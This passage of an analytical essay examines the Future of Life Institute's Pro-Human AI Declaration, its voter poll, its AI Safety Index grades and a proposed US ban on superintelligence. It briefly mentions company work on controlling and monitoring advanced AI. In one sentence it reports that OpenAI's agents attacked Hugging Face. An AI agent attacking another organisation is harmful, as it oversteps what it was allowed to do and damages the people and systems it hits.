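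The Declaration also closes a gap that Blue and Hogan found in the Asilomar privacy principle, which covered only data that people generate themselves. The Declaration covers all of a person's data and what a company infers from it. If an app infers from a woman's purchases that she is pregnant, she should be able to delete that inference as well as the list of purchases.

Fifteen of the 33 principles contain the word "must", compared with three of 23 at Asilomar. This count understates the change, because the most severe demands use "should". Superintelligence "should be prohibited", and there "should be criminal penalties" for certain executives. Both demands call for legislation, which would be binding once passed. Several other principles use the phrase "must not be allowed" about something companies might do, which makes sense only if a government forbids it.

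### Demands for new laws

The clearest demand is that executives face criminal penalties if they are responsible for prohibited AI systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm. Few earlier non-profit lists proposed penalties of this kind. The demand still depends on a legislature to pass the law and prosecutors to enforce it.

A legislature would also have to settle what makes an executive responsible. If a company's safety team warned that a model could help with a biological attack, the chief executive released it anyway, and an attack followed, most people would probably hold the chief executive responsible. Responsibility is less clear if a middle manager never passed the warning on. A law that punished only executives who knew of the danger would give them a reason to avoid hearing about it. Also punishing those who should have known would remove that reason,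 but it might deter careful people from taking the job.

Other demands are based on existing law. Companies would have to test chatbots before release "like drugs", to check whether they make users more suicidal or worsen mental illness. Developers would be liable for defects, and people would have longer to sue over harms that emerge slowly. AI systems that do the work of doctors, lawyers, therapists or financial advisers would have the same duties to their clients.

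Mittelstadt found that AI lacks a duty to put clients first. The Declaration would extend that duty to AI, but only in professions that already have it. It would cover a chatbot that gives medical advice but not a system that sets insurance premiums.

The Project Liberty Institute signed "in strong support" but noted that some provisions on liability and competition would need more detail before they could become policy.

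### The poll

On 19 and 20 February 2026, between the meeting and the Declaration's release, the Institute had pollsters ask 1,004 likely American voters about the principles. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80% preferred keeping humans in charge of AI, with strong oversight, and 10% preferred fast development with light regulation. Among Trump voters, the figures were 73% and 14%.

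Chance cannot explain the difference between 80% and 10%, because the poll's margin of error was only 4.7 percentage points. A simple random sample of 1,004 answers would have a margin of about 3.1 points (0.98 divided by the square root of 1,004). But the pollsters gave some answers more weight than others, which made the poll only as precise as one with about 435 equally weighted answers.

The choice of statements is a more serious problem. The Institute summarises the main pair as follows:

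- **Statement A:** AI serves people and does not replace them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentration of power, children and relationships have protection, privacy rights are strong, and companies answer for harms.
- **Statement B:** AI progress moves fast, the country avoids heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works.

Statement A combines half a dozen popular aims and mentions no drawbacks. A voter who wanted to protect children but otherwise preferred few rules had to accept or reject all of it. The Institute concluded that voters reject a "race to replace" people, but nothing in its summary of statement B involves replacing anyone.

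A harder test would state a drawback of each option. The pollsters could have asked people to choose between requiring government approval for powerful AI, even if this delays useful medicines, and allowing its release without approval, even if some systems cause serious harm. Most voters might still choose approval, but the majority would probably be smaller.

The Institute also asked about principles one at a time. On the superintelligence ban, 69% agreed, 9% disagreed and 22% did neither. This is better evidence because the question concerns a single proposal and includes its conditions. But survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and few have probably thought much about how scientists would reach a consensus on superintelligence.

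Javorsky told Nguyen that the group needed to validate its views with "real people". The poll does show that support for the principles extends beyond activists. However, the participants had already ratified the text, so voters could confirm it but not change it. The Montreal Declaration, by contrast, had gained principles after a public consultation.

### How the Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute also tries to influence companies by comparing them in its AI Safety Index, which it has published since 2024. The fourth edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

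The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, including company documents, test results, news reports and answers to a survey. They gave it to seven outside experts in AI research and governance. Each expert graded some or all of the domains from A to F and decided how much weight each indicator deserved. A company's grade in a domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domains. The Future of Life Institute published these results:

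| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades because the Institute rounds down. OpenAI's 2.28 counts as a C because a C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI has the same grade as Google DeepMind despite scoring noticeably higher.

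A grade can also combine different kinds of conduct. In this edition the Institute added an indicator on military use to the current harms domain. Anthropic had earlier lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, but reviewers criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school. It still received the highest mark in the domain, a B-. Someone who cares mostly about military use, or about whether chatbots are safe for children, will learn little from that mark.

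Every company got its lowest grade, or joint lowest, in existential safety. This domain covers a company's strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control, its monitoring of the AI it uses internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. The reviewers recognised some constructive efforts, such as Anthropic's classifiers and Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments, but judged them "entirely inadequate". One reviewer, David Krueger, told the Future of Life Institute that the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans was "scandalous".

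These marks are hard to interpret because the reviewers grade against an absolute standard. Nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, so a company could do more useful research than all its rivals and still deserve a low grade. A D+ will seem generous to readers who believe that companies shouldn't build such systems without a plan, and harsh to those who believe that researchers can only work out a plan by studying ever more capable models. The grades in this domain therefore depend more on the reviewers' opinions than those in domains like risk assessment, which can be based on facts such as whether a company ran a test.

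The grades also don't reflect the events of the following months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, which might have lowered the company's grade, and OpenAI delayed Astra in August, which might have raised it.

### Can a campaigner grade fairly?

The Institute wants to ban superintelligence, and in February 2026 it began an advertising campaign on AI that could cost up to $8 million. Low grades help that campaign. The Institute also chose the indicators, collected the evidence and picked the reviewers, so a company with a bad grade has reason to ask whether the result was decided in advance.

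Two of the ten indicators on information sharing involve the Institute directly: whether a company has endorsed the Statement on Superintelligence, and whether it returned the Institute's survey. The survey indicator is defensible, because answering questions about safety is a form of openness. The endorsement indicator is much harder to defend, because endorsing the ban shares no information, and a company may oppose it for good reasons and still be entirely open about its models.

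The effect on the results is probably small. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, each would account for a tenth of one domain, or a sixtieth of the overall score. Moving from an F (0) to an A (4) on one indicator would then raise the overall score by about 0.07, and doing so on both would raise it by about 0.13. Only one pair of neighbours in the ranking is closer than that. Z.ai, which returned the survey, finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, which did not. The survey could also be why xAI failed, since the company missed a D- by 0.05. Reviewers choose their own weights, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

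The panel's independence matters more. The Institute says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But four of the seven (Krueger, Russell, Sharon Li and Tegan Maharaj) have signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and a fifth, Sneha Revanur, leads an organisation that signed it. Yi Zeng signed the Institute's pause letter in 2023. Robert Trager directs an Oxford initiative that appears to belong to the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Aguirre co-founded. None of this is a financial conflict, and it would be odd to exclude every expert who worries about AI from judging its safety. Still, no reviewer seems to oppose the Institute's general position, and one who did might have caught an unfair grade.

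The best defence of the Index is that the Institute publishes its evidence for each company and indicator, along with the survey answers. A company that thinks a grade is unfair can show which fact the reviewers got wrong. The grades also don't simply follow who supports the Institute, since Elon Musk signed the pause letter and his company xAI still failed. But the Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether reviewers who signed the Declaration graded more harshly. It could publish the individual grades without names, which would protect the reviewers and partly answer the question.

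The ranking is more trustworthy than the grades, because a reviewer with a stricter view of AI would probably mark every company down and leave the order much the same. The Institute also acknowledges that it relies on what companies disclose and cannot verify most of it. A secretive company with good safeguards may get the same grade as one with none.

### From declarations to bills

Some of these documents have influenced American politics, though it is easy to overstate how much. The clearest example is an older text, the 2023 pause letter, which the laboratories ignored. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium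 Act*, quoted the letter's call for governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". His office also quoted the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the letter was only part of the argument.

Sanders went further on 3 September, when he and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator sets safety rules. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says the United States would seek international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence. This provision at least addresses the objection about China, although China would have to agree.

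The Future of Life Institute had contact with both sponsors. On 15 September it held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, listed Sanders and Casar among the speakers, and Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*, reported that several hundred people attended. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, while Bannon argued that Congress would be too slow and the president should act alone. The sponsors had announced their bill 12 days earlier, so the Assembly cannot have given them the idea.

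The bill's terms also differ from the Institute's. The Statement on Superintelligence allows for an end to the ban, whereas the bill would make it permanent. The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system could therefore qualify without far exceeding human ability. Depending on how a court interpreted "a broad range", the bill might prohibit models that companies already sell. The Institute may have helped to make the idea of a ban respectable, but there is no direct evidence that it shaped this bill.

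The Future of Life Institute has had more practical success in Florida. It says Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies in March 2026 to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI. This is far less than the Declaration demands, but a family whose child has been harmed by a chatbot could use the form without waiting for Congress.

When Sanders and Casar unveiled the full bill on 23 September, several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Violations could in some cases bring up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to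 agree on much milder rules.
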